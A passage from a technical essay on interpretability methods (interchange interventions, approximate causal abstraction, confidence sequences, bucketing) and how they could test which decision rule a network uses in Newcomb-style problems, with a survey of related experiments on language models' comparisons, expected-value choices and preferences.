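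The check measures the size of an effect, so it can miss a wrong direction whose effect is the right size. In the three-neuron network above, swapping along the sum of the disconnected and dormant neurons changes the output exactly as much as copying the whole state does.

### States the network never reaches by itself

An effect of the right size may also depend on putting the network in a state that doesn't occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues show that such states are hard to avoid in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r around (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Every such swap produces a natural state only if the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes of the swapped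 coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured departures from natural states in practice for three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

Swaps of D are especially prone to this, because q and the link determine D. If the layer still holds q and the link, any swap that changes D makes the three inconsistent, for example by combining a q of 0.5 with a D of 0.8. A more extreme case occurs when the source describes a perfect predictor and the base mentions no prediction. The network then treats the contents of the box as certain to match its act although nothing in the story connects them, a state that no real problem produces.

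#### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure "harmless" when it does not change what later layers compute. For example, a swap might change only the size of a number when later layers use only its sign. They call a departure "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

They demonstrate this with a small network in which three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The experimenter runs the network on a class-B input and adds the average difference between the two classes' states to the resulting state. In one of their two cases, the score rises from 0 to 0.5, as the hypothesis predicts. But the whole increase comes from a unit that is 0 for every natural input of either class. The effect disappears if the experimenter moves the altered state back into the region spanned by natural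 class-A states.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a context value and a class C. After the same intervention, the network outputs A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the intervention, it would output C only once the value reached 1. In a decision experiment, a swap might correctly produce one-boxing when there are two options but a wrong choice when the network can also decline both boxes. Repeating the swaps with a third option like this, and in several stories, would catch some of these cases.

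#### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To reduce the departures, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss. It penalises the distance between each swapped state and the average of the natural states that have the values the swapped state is supposed to have. They tried it on the price task from the earlier Boundless DAS experiment. With a small weight on the term, the swapped states moved closer to natural ones and IIA did not fall.

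On an artificial task with ten classes, they used only a version of this term that applies to the variable's own directions. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of states into the other. Divergence fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS, which had an IIA of 99.7%, to 0.007 with the added term, which had an IIA of 99.9%. When they tested directions on a group of classes left out of training, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

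Applying the penalty only to a variable's own directions suits D better, because a penalty on the whole state would also pull q and the link towards new values. To swap D = 0.8 into a base with M = 10, the experimenter would average states from problems that have both values under the rule being tested. No natural states combine a perfect predictor with a story that has no prediction, so there is nothing to average and that pair should not count towards the result. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures from natural states only lower the risk of hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

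### When later layers compensate

Later layers may also compensate for an intervention, which makes the altered part of the network look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model with values from other prompts. When they did this to layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the support that the model's answer had lost. They conclude that a weak effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

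Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation for removed components in several families of models and on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss. Normalisation, which rescales the state, may account for 30% of it. Removing a component tends to shrink the state, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left.

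The word "self-repair" suggests that later layers react to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were opposing the component all along, and that removing it leaves them less to oppose. In four models that judged statements true or false, they moved the activations of one or two important neurons step by step towards their values on the opposite statement. Let λ be 1 when the activation is unchanged and −1 after a full swap. The contribution of a later component then follows

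contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component and class of statement. A component that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Instead, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the important neurons. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the values in between fairly well. Beyond a full swap, where activations leave their natural range, the response levelled off.

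If this account holds for decisions, the opposing components also act when D changes normally, so whole-state patching on matched pairs already includes their effect. If swapping D alone has a much smaller effect than whole-state patching, the network may store another copy of D elsewhere. The experimenter can also raise D in small steps while holding M at 2. The log-odds should rise linearly and favour one-boxing once D passes 0.5. A flat stretch followed by a jump would suggest that the intervention had activated some mechanism.

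### What a claim about the interventional rule should report

Suppose an experimenter wants to report that a network uses the interventional rule. Besides IIA on the separating pairs, the report should give:

- **The ordinary effect of q.** With M = 10, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 should make one-boxing much likelier when the link is causal and leave the log-odds unchanged otherwise. If the log-odds shift under the other links, successful swaps cannot rescue the claim.
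- **Learned and whole-state effects side by side.** These should be in log-odds, at the same place, on pairs that differ only in q. The rival rules need the same comparison. If the conditional rule passes only through directions at places where whole-state patching does nothing, as with the q-neuron and the D-neuron, its score doesn't count against the interventional rule.
- **The training objective.** The experimenter should retrain the directions with the whole-state effect as the target on the matched pairs, and say whether the result on the separating pairs survives.
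- **The effect with attention held fixed.** A network may normally use attention to carry D to the place where it chooses, so a drop is suspicious only if it is much larger than the drop for whole-state patching.
- **How far the swapped states are from natural ones.** Results for combinations of M and D that occur in real problems should be separate from results for combinations that do not, and some swaps should include a third act.
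- **The size of failed swaps.** Where a swap of D has little effect, the report should say whether swapping D at several places together has more, because the network may hold more than one copy.

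## Interpreting an imperfect score

Suppose the search has passed its controls, the swaps have passed the checks for false effects, and the conditional rule gets an IIA of 85%. The network may follow the rule slightly inaccurately on every problem, or exactly on most problems and not at all on the others. The figure may also be inaccurate because the experimenter tried only a few hundred swaps. Each possibility supports a different claim about the network, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

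### Approximate abstraction

Most scientific models are inexact. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas but still extremely useful. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) therefore turns the equation that defines abstraction into a distance. In an exact abstraction, translating from the network to the algorithm before the run gives the same state as translating after it. In an approximate abstraction, the two states can differ. The distance is the largest gap between them over all permitted interventions and inputs, and the algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction if this distance is at most α.

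Geiger and colleagues generalise this to

S over interventions i drawn from P of Sim(τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i))).

Sim measures how close the two end states are, P gives how often each intervention occurs, and S summarises the results. IIA is the special case in which Sim checks only whether the outputs agree and S is the average. Beckers and colleagues' first definition uses a distance for Sim and the maximum for S.

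In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, an algorithm that can add only multiples of ten is used to describe ordinary addition. The translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten, so the correct sum of 17 and 25, which is 42, becomes 40, while the algorithm adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. If all last digits are equally likely, the algorithm is off by 10 in 45% of cases and right in the rest. Its average error is 4.5, although it never makes an error of that size, and its worst error is 10.

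#### A tiny error in D can reverse the choice

With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, M is 1,000 and the choice switches from two boxes to one at D = 0.001. Suppose a network follows the interventional rule except that its D is 0.002 instead of 0. M × D is then 2, so the network takes one box where the interventional rule recommends taking both.

How bad this error is depends on Sim. If we compare values of D, which can range from −1 to 1, the network is almost perfect. If we compare acts, it is wrong. If we compare expected winnings, the error costs $1,000 when as much as $1,001,000 is at stake.

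Beckers and colleagues prove that if a system differs by at most α from one that the algorithm describes exactly, the algorithm's error is at most k × α, where k is the largest ratio of a high-level difference to the low-level difference behind it. Here a difference of 0.002 in D produces a difference of 1 in the act, so k is 500 and the bound is 1, which allows complete disagreement.

An error in D does not change a network's choice if it is smaller than the distance from D to 1/M. The experimenter can therefore lower M to distinguish this network from one that follows the conditional rule with a 99% accurate predictor. With the famous prizes, both networks take one box. With M = 100, this network's M × D is 0.2, so it takes both boxes. The other network has D = 0.98, so its M × D is 98 and it still takes one box.

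#### Average and worst-case error

Suppose two networks are tested on ten problems in which D should be 0 under the interventional rule. Network A has D = 0.002 in all ten. Network B has D = 0 in nine and D = 0.8 in the tenth.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in D | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Largest error in D | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Correct acts with M = 1,000 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
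| Correct acts with M = 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Network A is the better match for a claim about how the network calculates D, and Network B for a claim about what it chooses at high stakes.

Beckers and colleagues also define a version that counts only errors of at least some size β. With β = 0.01, network A has no such errors and network B has them in 10% of problems. With β = 0.001, network A has them in 100% of problems and network B still has them in 10%. So it makes sense to use the prizes to set β at the smallest error that could change an act.

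Another of their versions averages over inputs but reports the score for the worst intervention. For the network that follows the conditional rule, the interventional hypothesis had an IIA of 83% over all 144 swaps. If we average separately for each source, it scores 100% for eight sources and 50% for the other four, so this version gives 50%. This version shows which values of D the hypothesis gets wrong.

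#### Which interventions to count

Beckers and colleagues let the experimenter weight the low-level ways of carrying out an intervention by how likely they are. For example, a room can average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but someone who sets it to 70°F does not usually consider that case, so it can be given little weight. In a decision experiment, a D of 0.8 might come from a story about a predictor, a machine or a hidden trait, and the score depends on how often each kind of story appears.

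*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how much the score depends on the choice of swaps and the choice of measure. One test compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a compressed version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks gave the same answer 98% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 56% of the time. In another test at the 50% setting, the score was 67% based on the chosen digits alone and 58% based on the full probabilities, a larger gap than random variation would explain. At lower settings, the choice of measure made no detectable difference. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the swaps behind it.

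### Different rules on different problems

A network with an imperfect score may be following a single rule with some error, or it may use different rules on different problems. For example, it might follow the conditional rule when the problem mentions a predictor and the interventional rule otherwise. To test for this, we write each of the twelve problems in two versions, one with a predictor and one without, using the wording changes that separate the vocabulary from the link.

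The 24 problems give 576 base-source pairs. If the swapped part holds the network's D, each of the three rules is wrong on 48 pairs and so scores 91.7%. The conditional and interventional hypotheses make different predictions on 96 pairs, and each is right on exactly half of them. An experimenter could easily conclude from this even split that the network chooses at random, although its choices are perfectly consistent.

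#### Combining models

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70% means that an analysis is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose assigning different inputs to different high-level models:

1. For each model, try swaps in both directions between every two inputs, and give the pair a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. Choose a minimum IIA. For each model, start with the inputs that have the highest total weight and keep adding inputs while the average weight stays above the minimum.
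3. Keep the model that covers the most inputs, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

One of the models is trivial: its single intermediate variable already holds the answer, so it always fits and explains nothing. For a decision rule, the trivial model is the hypothesis that a given part of the network's state holds the finished decision. The strength of a combined hypothesis is the share of inputs it assigns to nontrivial models. Requiring a higher IIA usually lowers the strength, because more inputs must be assigned to the trivial model.

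Pîslar and colleagues tried this on the GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers. In the middle layers, the causal models for the three partial sums each matched GPT-2 only some of the time, and the one that starts by adding the first two numbers fitted best. They think this is because GPT-2 has no access to the third number while it processes the second. They then assigned all 1,000 possible inputs to causal models at layer 7. When they required an IIA of 90% or more, combinations of causal models explained more inputs than any single one.

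The gain was clearer on a task with 64 true-or-false expressions. At a required IIA of 100%, single models explained at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models explained 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every single model and every combination explained all the inputs.

The same thing happens with the network that responds to the word "predictor". If we require a score of 100%, the conditional rule covers 20 of the 24 problems, and the interventional rule covers the other four, which have a non-causal link, q = 0.9 and no predictor. If we require only 90%, the conditional rule covers all 24, because its average score is 91.7%, and we would not learn that the network has a second rule.

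Even at 100%, the division of problems among the rules isn't unique. The logical rule also fits 20 of the 24 problems. If the procedure starts with that rule, it needs both other rules to cover the remaining four. All these combinations fit perfectly, so the experimenter has to choose one on other grounds, such as having fewer rules or a simpler boundary between them.

#### Sorting inputs into buckets

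Pîslar and colleagues need the rival models written down in advance. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start with one hypothesis and look for the inputs on which it works. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, find an alignment, and draw an interchangeability graph. Each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A clique is a group in which every two points are joined, so the hypothesis holds for every swap within a clique.

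Finding the largest clique is computationally hard, and a single failed swap can break up a good group. Li and colleagues therefore use a greedy search for quasi-cliques, groups with at least 98% of the possible lines, which they call buckets. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the boundary probably reflects something systematic about the network and not an accident of the sample.

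In their logic task, for example, they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a comparison between two symbols in the input. They deliberately began with a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one place in layer 7, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78. Bucketing then split the inputs into two buckets, one where "o₁ and o₂" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps mostly succeeded within each bucket and failed between them.

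This part of the state holds o₃, which explains the score. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the answer is o₃, so swapping o₃ looks like swapping the answer. If each comparison is true half the time, a part that held only o₃ would score 81% when tested for the answer, close to what Li and colleagues measured. They then added "o₁ and o₂" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated o₁ from o₂. This showed that the network does not use the equivalent formula (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

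However, a high score within a bucket can be misleading. When "o₁ and o₂" is true, the answer is true whatever o₃ is, so swaps in that bucket were almost certain to succeed. Another of their experiments, a search for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's state that holds the main language of a city, has the same weakness. The IIA was only 14.3% overall but about 98% within a bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping English for English should change nothing, so success there is weak evidence that the part holds the language. In a decision experiment, a bucket in which every prize is small would have the same problem, since no value of D would lead to one-boxing. Each bucket should contain enough pairs on which the rival rules predict different acts.

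Suppose we test only the conditional rule on the network that responds to the word "predictor". The graph has a clique of 20 problems. Adding any of the other four would lower the share of lines to about 95%, so the 98% requirement excludes them. A 90% requirement would include two of them. A classifier given the wording, link, prize and q of each problem could then learn what the excluded problems have in common, and we could use new stories to test whether it had learned the right boundary. For example, a story about a "forecaster" would show whether the network responds to the word or to the idea.

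For decision problems, the step that keeps only correct answers needs changing. If "correct" means "as the conditional rule recommends", this step would remove two of the four problems that reveal the second rule. It is better to exclude the problems that the network misunderstood, whichever option it chose.

The classifier can also use the network's own features. In a task where Gemma-2-2B had to recall who did what from a list of ten short statements, Li and colleagues tested whether the model finds the answer by its position in the list. This hypothesis held near the ends of the list and failed in the middle. A classifier based on position selected a group of inputs with an IIA of 90%, while one based on the model's internal features selected a group with 98%. So the boundary between inputs where a hypothesis holds and inputs where it fails may differ slightly from the one a person would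 draw.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly single-variable hypotheses, and that large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact. This limitation applies to a full decision rule, which has at least the variables D and M.

### How many swaps are enough

The running example has so few problems that one can try every pair. With stories for a language model, the experimenter has to sample. If the experimenter draws n pairs independently, then with 95% confidence the true IIA lies within

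√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

of the measured one. This comes to about 14 percentage points for 100 swaps, and it takes 738 swaps to reach 5 points. A thousand swaps built from the same ten stories are not a thousand independent draws, so they tell us less about new stories than the formula suggests.

The formula also assumes that the experimenter fixed n in advance. Someone who checks the score every hundred swaps and stops when it is good will tend to report a score that is too high by chance. Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% confidence, all contain the true value, so the experimenter can stop at any time. After 738 swaps, the simplest such sequence allows an error of 11 points, compared with 5 for the single interval.

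A better confidence sequence uses betting. For each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler bets against it as the results come in. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so we can reject any value against which that happens. The values that remain form an interval, which shrinks faster when the results vary little. For the compressed digit network with gentle swaps, Asiaee needed 1,219 samples with the simple sequence and 93 with the betting sequence to establish at least 90% agreement. In another comparison, two compression methods differed by 3.3 points. The margin of error was 6.7 points with the simple sequence and 1.6 with the betting sequence, so the difference could be distinguished from zero only with the betting sequence.

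#### Looking for failures without biasing the score

An experimenter who notices failures in stories without predictors will want to test more of them, but the plain average will then understate the IIA. Asiaee corrects for this by sampling from a mixture of the original plan and the targeted one, then weighting each result by the probability of drawing that test under the original plan divided by its probability under the mixture.

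Suppose half of the stories in the original plan mention a predictor, and the network follows the hypothesis in all of those and in none of the others. The true score is 50%. If the experimenter draws half the samples from the failures and the rest from the original plan, only a quarter of the sampled stories mention a predictor, and the plain average is 25%. Giving each success a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2 brings the estimate back to 50%.

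In Asiaee's tests, both targeted plans needed a higher median number of samples than random sampling. To show that a poor match was below 70%, the median was 88 for random sampling, 118 for a targeted plan that learned from earlier failures, and 201 for a fixed targeted plan. To show that a good match was above 90%, the medians were 1,217 for random sampling, 3,800 for the plan that learned, and 1,708 for the fixed plan. Each median comes from only five runs, but the results suggest that targeting is more useful for collecting examples of failures than for measuring how common they are.

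#### Choosing the best of many searches

A search over 3,200 places for three rules produces 9,600 scores. If only the best is reported, the simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 9,600. Measuring each score to within 5 points then takes 2,572 swaps instead of 738. Computing the final scores on problems kept out of the search takes fewer swaps, because the correction then only has to cover three scores, one for each rule.

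Asiaee points out that none of this shows that the measure captures the right idea of a mechanism. A narrow interval around 91.7% for the network that responds to "predictor" would be correct for all three rules.

### Predicting choices on untested problems

One reason to learn a network's decision rule is to predict what it will do in untested situations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables located by swaps help with such predictions. On five tasks, including the price task, they changed the inputs in ways that lowered the models' accuracy and tried to predict which answers would be right.

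Huang and colleagues' best method takes the key variable from the new input and swaps it into several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model then gives the same answer it gave to the new input, it is probably using the mechanism that worked before, and the method predicts that the answer is correct. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked right answers above wrong ones. On familiar inputs, their method did about as well as using the model's confidence, or slightly better, and on altered inputs it did clearly better. On average, it improved the score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

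A similar method could work for decisions if the prediction combined the new story's D with each base's M. Suppose a new story has a predictor that is right 90% of the time. The experimenter measures the story's D, as before, by swapping it into tested problems with closely spaced prizes. If D is about 0.8, the network should take one box in the new story whenever the large prize is more than about 1.25 times the small one. This checks each new story directly, so it doesn't rely on a high IIA carrying over from old stories to new ones.

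#### When a finding should generalise

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a result carries over to new cases only if the evidence has ruled out the explanations under which it would fail there. They want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and which hypotheses those interventions can't distinguish. They illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

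Suppose that every story in a test mentions a predictor and the conditional rule scores 100%. This result fits a network that always follows the conditional rule and equally fits one that follows it only when a story mentions a predictor. Both hypotheses predict the same choice in a new story about a predictor, so we can make that prediction with some confidence. They predict different choices in a story where a gene influences both a habit and a disease, so the test supports no prediction there, no matter how many swaps it included. Testing a few stories without predictors would do more to distinguish the hypotheses than testing many more with them.

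Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. They judged the strength of a claim by verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of wrong findings.

They also say that swaps mainly support claims about average effects over a set of prompts, and that establishing what a model would have done on one particular prompt is much harder. This seems too cautious for a network without randomness, since the experimenter can rerun the same problem with only D changed. Their point about moving from tested problems to untested ones still holds.

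#### Objections to the causal view

Some researchers doubt that one needs to identify the true mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team measures its progress by results on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be tested now.

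For decision rules, this suggests predicting a network's choices in new stories from its D and, separately, from its past choices alone, then comparing the accuracy of the two. If D did not improve the predictions, there would be little practical reason to look for it. Huang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found that the internal variables helped.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite probes, built on automatically discovered features, that worked on the original data but failed on different data. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because a pragmatist could choose a harder proxy. An explanation found using only stories with a predictor would satisfy both sides if it also predicted choices in stories without one.

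According to Joshi and colleagues, Barbiero and colleagues take another view, defining a good explanation by the changes that should leave it the same. For a decision rule, these would include renaming the boxes, reordering the options and stating the prizes in another currency. None of these should affect D, and an experimenter can test each one with swaps. Joshi and colleagues consider this view compatible with their own approach but worry that people will test only the changes that seem meaningful to them. A network might treat two groups of stories differently because of a feature we have no word for, and we would then have no reason to vary that feature.

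## What tests on networks that make choices have found

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used causal abstraction to test whether a network follows the conditional, interventional or logical rule. The closest evidence comes from experiments on single parts of a decision, such as comparing two numbers, tracking one's surroundings or planning several moves ahead.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) intervenes on answers to Newcomb's problem, including a "one-box tendency" among the behaviours it examines. To elicit this behaviour, it instructs a model to answer as someone who trusts predictive systems and wants the best long-term outcome. The opposite instructions describe someone who doubts such systems and prefers a guaranteed reward. The two characters differ in their trust in the predictor, their values and their choice, so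 a direction that separates them could push a model towards one box without changing how it derives D. The contrast also does not separate the rules, since a chooser who follows the conditional rule but doubts the predictor also takes both boxes.

### Comparing two quantities

In the running example, every rule ends by comparing M × D with 1. The cleanest result on comparisons comes from the 2023 experiment in which Alpaca judged whether a price lay between two bounds. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, the two already described and two others. All four answer every question correctly, so only swaps could distinguish them.

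| What the intermediate variables hold | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| Both bounds, as a single interval | 72% | about 60% |
| The midpoint of the bounds | 70% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms are compatible, since the first leaves the check on the upper bound to the last step. Together they suggest that Alpaca checks the price against each bound before it answers. The results of these checks were easiest to swap a token or two after the price, around layer 10, and appeared again at the final token.

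The variables also survived changes to the task. IIA was still 83% when Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the question or changed the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". On a network with random weights, the search found directions with an IIA of up to 69%, but those fell to 0% under the same changes. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, IIA still reached 71%, so Alpaca probably made the same checks and narrowly missed the right answer. A similar analysis could help show whether a network's wrong choice came from a different decision rule or from an error in applying the same one.

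The two numbers in an expected-value comparison are products, which makes the quantities that Sasaki and colleagues studied in June 2026 a closer analogy. A length such as 110 cm is a number multiplied by a unit, much as M × D is a prize multiplied by a difference in probability. They used DAS to compare four sets of variables, again all sufficient for a perfect answer. On matched pairs in Qwen3-4B-Base, with chance at 50%, they found:

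- the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units: 89.1%
- the two total lengths: 80.8%
- the difference between the numbers, with each unit separate: 80.5%
- both numbers and both units, all separate: 77.7%

Swapping the sources for the two best variables, or using random directions, reduced IIA to about chance. The differences also scored best in the other models and unit systems tested.

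This doesn't by itself show that the models use a crude shortcut. Suppose a chooser can have a probability p₁ of winning V₁ or a probability p₂ of winning V₂. The first gamble has the higher expected value exactly when

(log V₁ − log V₂) + (log p₁ − log p₂) > 0.

A network could therefore compare prizes with prizes and probabilities with probabilities, add the results, and follow expected value perfectly without calculating the expected value of either gamble. The algorithm that scored 89.1% adds the differences in this way. The models' ordinary answers are the evidence for a crude shortcut, because they depended heavily on which number and which unit was larger. In one set of comparisons, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was at least ten times the other but below 80% when they were within a factor of about 1.6.

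That drop makes D harder to measure. With D = 0.8, prizes of 1.2 and 1.3 put M × D at 0.96 and 1.04. A network that compares values this imprecisely would often choose wrongly at those prizes even if its D were exact. Experimenters testing such a network should estimate D from choices over a wide range of prizes rather than from the single point where the choice flips. Sasaki and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out other mechanisms, and their tests covered only short answers without written reasoning.

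### Choosing by expected value

The closest thing to an internal test of expected value is *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, from November 2026. Seven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters could either answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, but consulting the expert deducted points. A model that maximises its expected score should consult when the expert's stated accuracy, minus the deduction, is higher than its confidence in its own answer. The researchers measured that confidence separately.

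All seven models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident, but they hardly responded to the expert's accuracy. When consulting carried no penalty, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the consultation rate by between −4 and +6 percentage points, while the expected-score rule implied a rise of 42 to 72. When the penalty for waiting was 1.5 points, a model scored less with a correct answer from the expert than with a wrong answer of its own, yet the models consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases.

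In further tests without knowledge questions, the models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Given the two accuracies and the cost, they picked the act with the higher expected score only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, when always picking the same act would have been right 50% of the time. When the researchers supplied both expected scores, this rose to between 83.4% and 99.7%. So the models could compare expected scores fairly well but often failed to calculate them, at least with their reasoning mode switched off.

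The researchers then patched whole states between versions of the same question in three of the models. In 18 of 36 comparisons, patching in both directions shifted the preference for consulting as they had predicted. But they based their predictions on how the models ordinarily behaved, not on the expected-score rule. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, patching the state at the number giving the cost reproduced the effect of introducing a cost. In ordinary runs, a small cost made these two models consult more often, by 5.0 and 1.2 points, whereas the rule implied decreases of 12.9 and 11.7 points. The patched state therefore carries information about the cost and affects the choice, but the models do not use it as a cost. A swap that reproduced this effect would count as evidence against a match between the model and the expected-score rule if it were scored against that rule.

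Training can improve a network's choices without producing the variable that a causal abstraction test would look for. Fine-tuning three of the models reduced the points they lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87%. It also made their choices less consistent between conditions that had the same expected score but combined different accuracies and costs. A network that compared a single expected score with its confidence would choose the same way in those conditions. The same check is easy to run for a decision rule before searching the network for a variable. With a causal link, M = 2 with q = 0.9 and M = 4 with q = 0.7 both give M × D = 1.6, so a network that follows any of the rules should be equally likely to take one box in each case.

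#### Bids in the St. Petersburg game

Other models seem to calculate expected values very well. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest amount. At the higher of two randomness settings, 26 of the models also gave finite bids, with a median of $10.

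When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, its expected payoff became $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid that amount. The medians imply that at least eleven models bid more for the limited game than for the original, which is hard to reconcile with any stable set of utilities. The limited game pays the same as the original if heads comes up within 20 tosses and less if it doesn't, so anyone who prefers more money should bid at least as much for the original. Diminishing utility of money could explain a low bid for the original, but not a higher bid for the limited game.

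The models may have given a familiar answer to the famous version and calculated their bids when the limit made that possible. The test measured only behaviour, and Huang, Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't identify what inside the models produced the bids. But it suggests a good internal test, because a bid provides much more information than a choice between two options. One could copy the network's internal representation of the limit from a 13-toss game into a 20-toss game and see whether the bid falls from $21 to $14. A network that had only memorised the answer for 20 tosses would be unlikely to pass.

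### Beliefs, values and acts

In October 2026, Okcu and colleagues tried to measure beliefs, values and acts in the same agent. The language model gpt-oss-20b moved through a 9-by-9 grid described in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inverse reinforcement learning to infer from its moves how much it valued each state. The *belief–action gap* is the difference in expected value between the best move and the model's actual move, calculated from those estimated beliefs and values.

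Written reasoning reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but it did not make the beliefs clearer. On states the probes had not seen, their accuracy for the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% afterwards. The inferred values are the weakest part of the measurement, since they predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four moves to choose from. The gap may have fallen partly just because the value estimates fitted better after reasoning.

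Direct questions also suggested that the model's beliefs and actions can diverge. In the reasoning examined this way, the model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers about its surroundings switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall and walked into it.

The researchers then intervened on the text and on the activations, and forced the model to choose immediately:

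| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with a passage from another decision (396 pairs) | 60% to 67% probability for the other decision's move, 13% to 17% for the original |
| Add a sentence recommending the second-choice move | the model switched in 62.5% to 100% of cases, least often when it was already confident |
| Push activations in a direction associated with a move | that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as for a random direction |
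| Swap a small part of the state over the last 12 tokens or fewer | no switches to the intended move |
| Swap the whole state over those tokens | 20.8% switched to the intended move |

The text can affect the choice only through the activations computed from it, so it would be wrong to conclude that the text causes the choice and the activations do not. The comparison was also uneven, because a transplanted passage could be as long as 90% of the other decision's reasoning, while the activation edits covered at most 12 tokens and left the earlier text available to the model. Swapping the whole state at those tokens redirected only a fifth of the choices, so most of what determined the move probably reached the answer from elsewhere, leaving little for the smaller edits to change.

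The 396 text swaps also do not show that beliefs determined the moves, because a transplanted passage contains another decision's beliefs, plans and sometimes its conclusion. To test a belief, one would change a single statement in the reasoning, such as whether there is a wall above the agent, and check whether the move changes as the values predict.

A model may make some choices before it writes any reasoning that an experimenter could edit. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used probes to detect decisions, such as whether to call a tool, before the written reasoning began, and then suppressed or added the signal to see how the reasoning changed. In the grid, by contrast, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and changed its preference six times on average before settling. The tasks may explain the difference, because a request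 often makes it obvious whether a tool is needed, whereas a route through a grid has to be worked out. An experimenter can't assume that a model settles Newcomb's problem at the same stage as it does in either task.

#### Interventions on preferences

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) studied preferences with the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split money with another who has no say. Copying selected features of the model's state between runs with a generous prompt and runs with a selfish one was enough to change how much the model gave away. The game involves no uncertainty, so the result concerns only utilities.

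Those features might represent how much the model values the other player's money, or only that the prompt asked for generosity. Varying the probability that a gift reaches the other player could distinguish the two. The features' effect on the model's choice should shrink as that probability falls if they represent a utility, but might stay the same if they represent an instruction to be generous. Similarly, varying the prize can test whether a feature represents a credence.

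### Plans in game-playing networks

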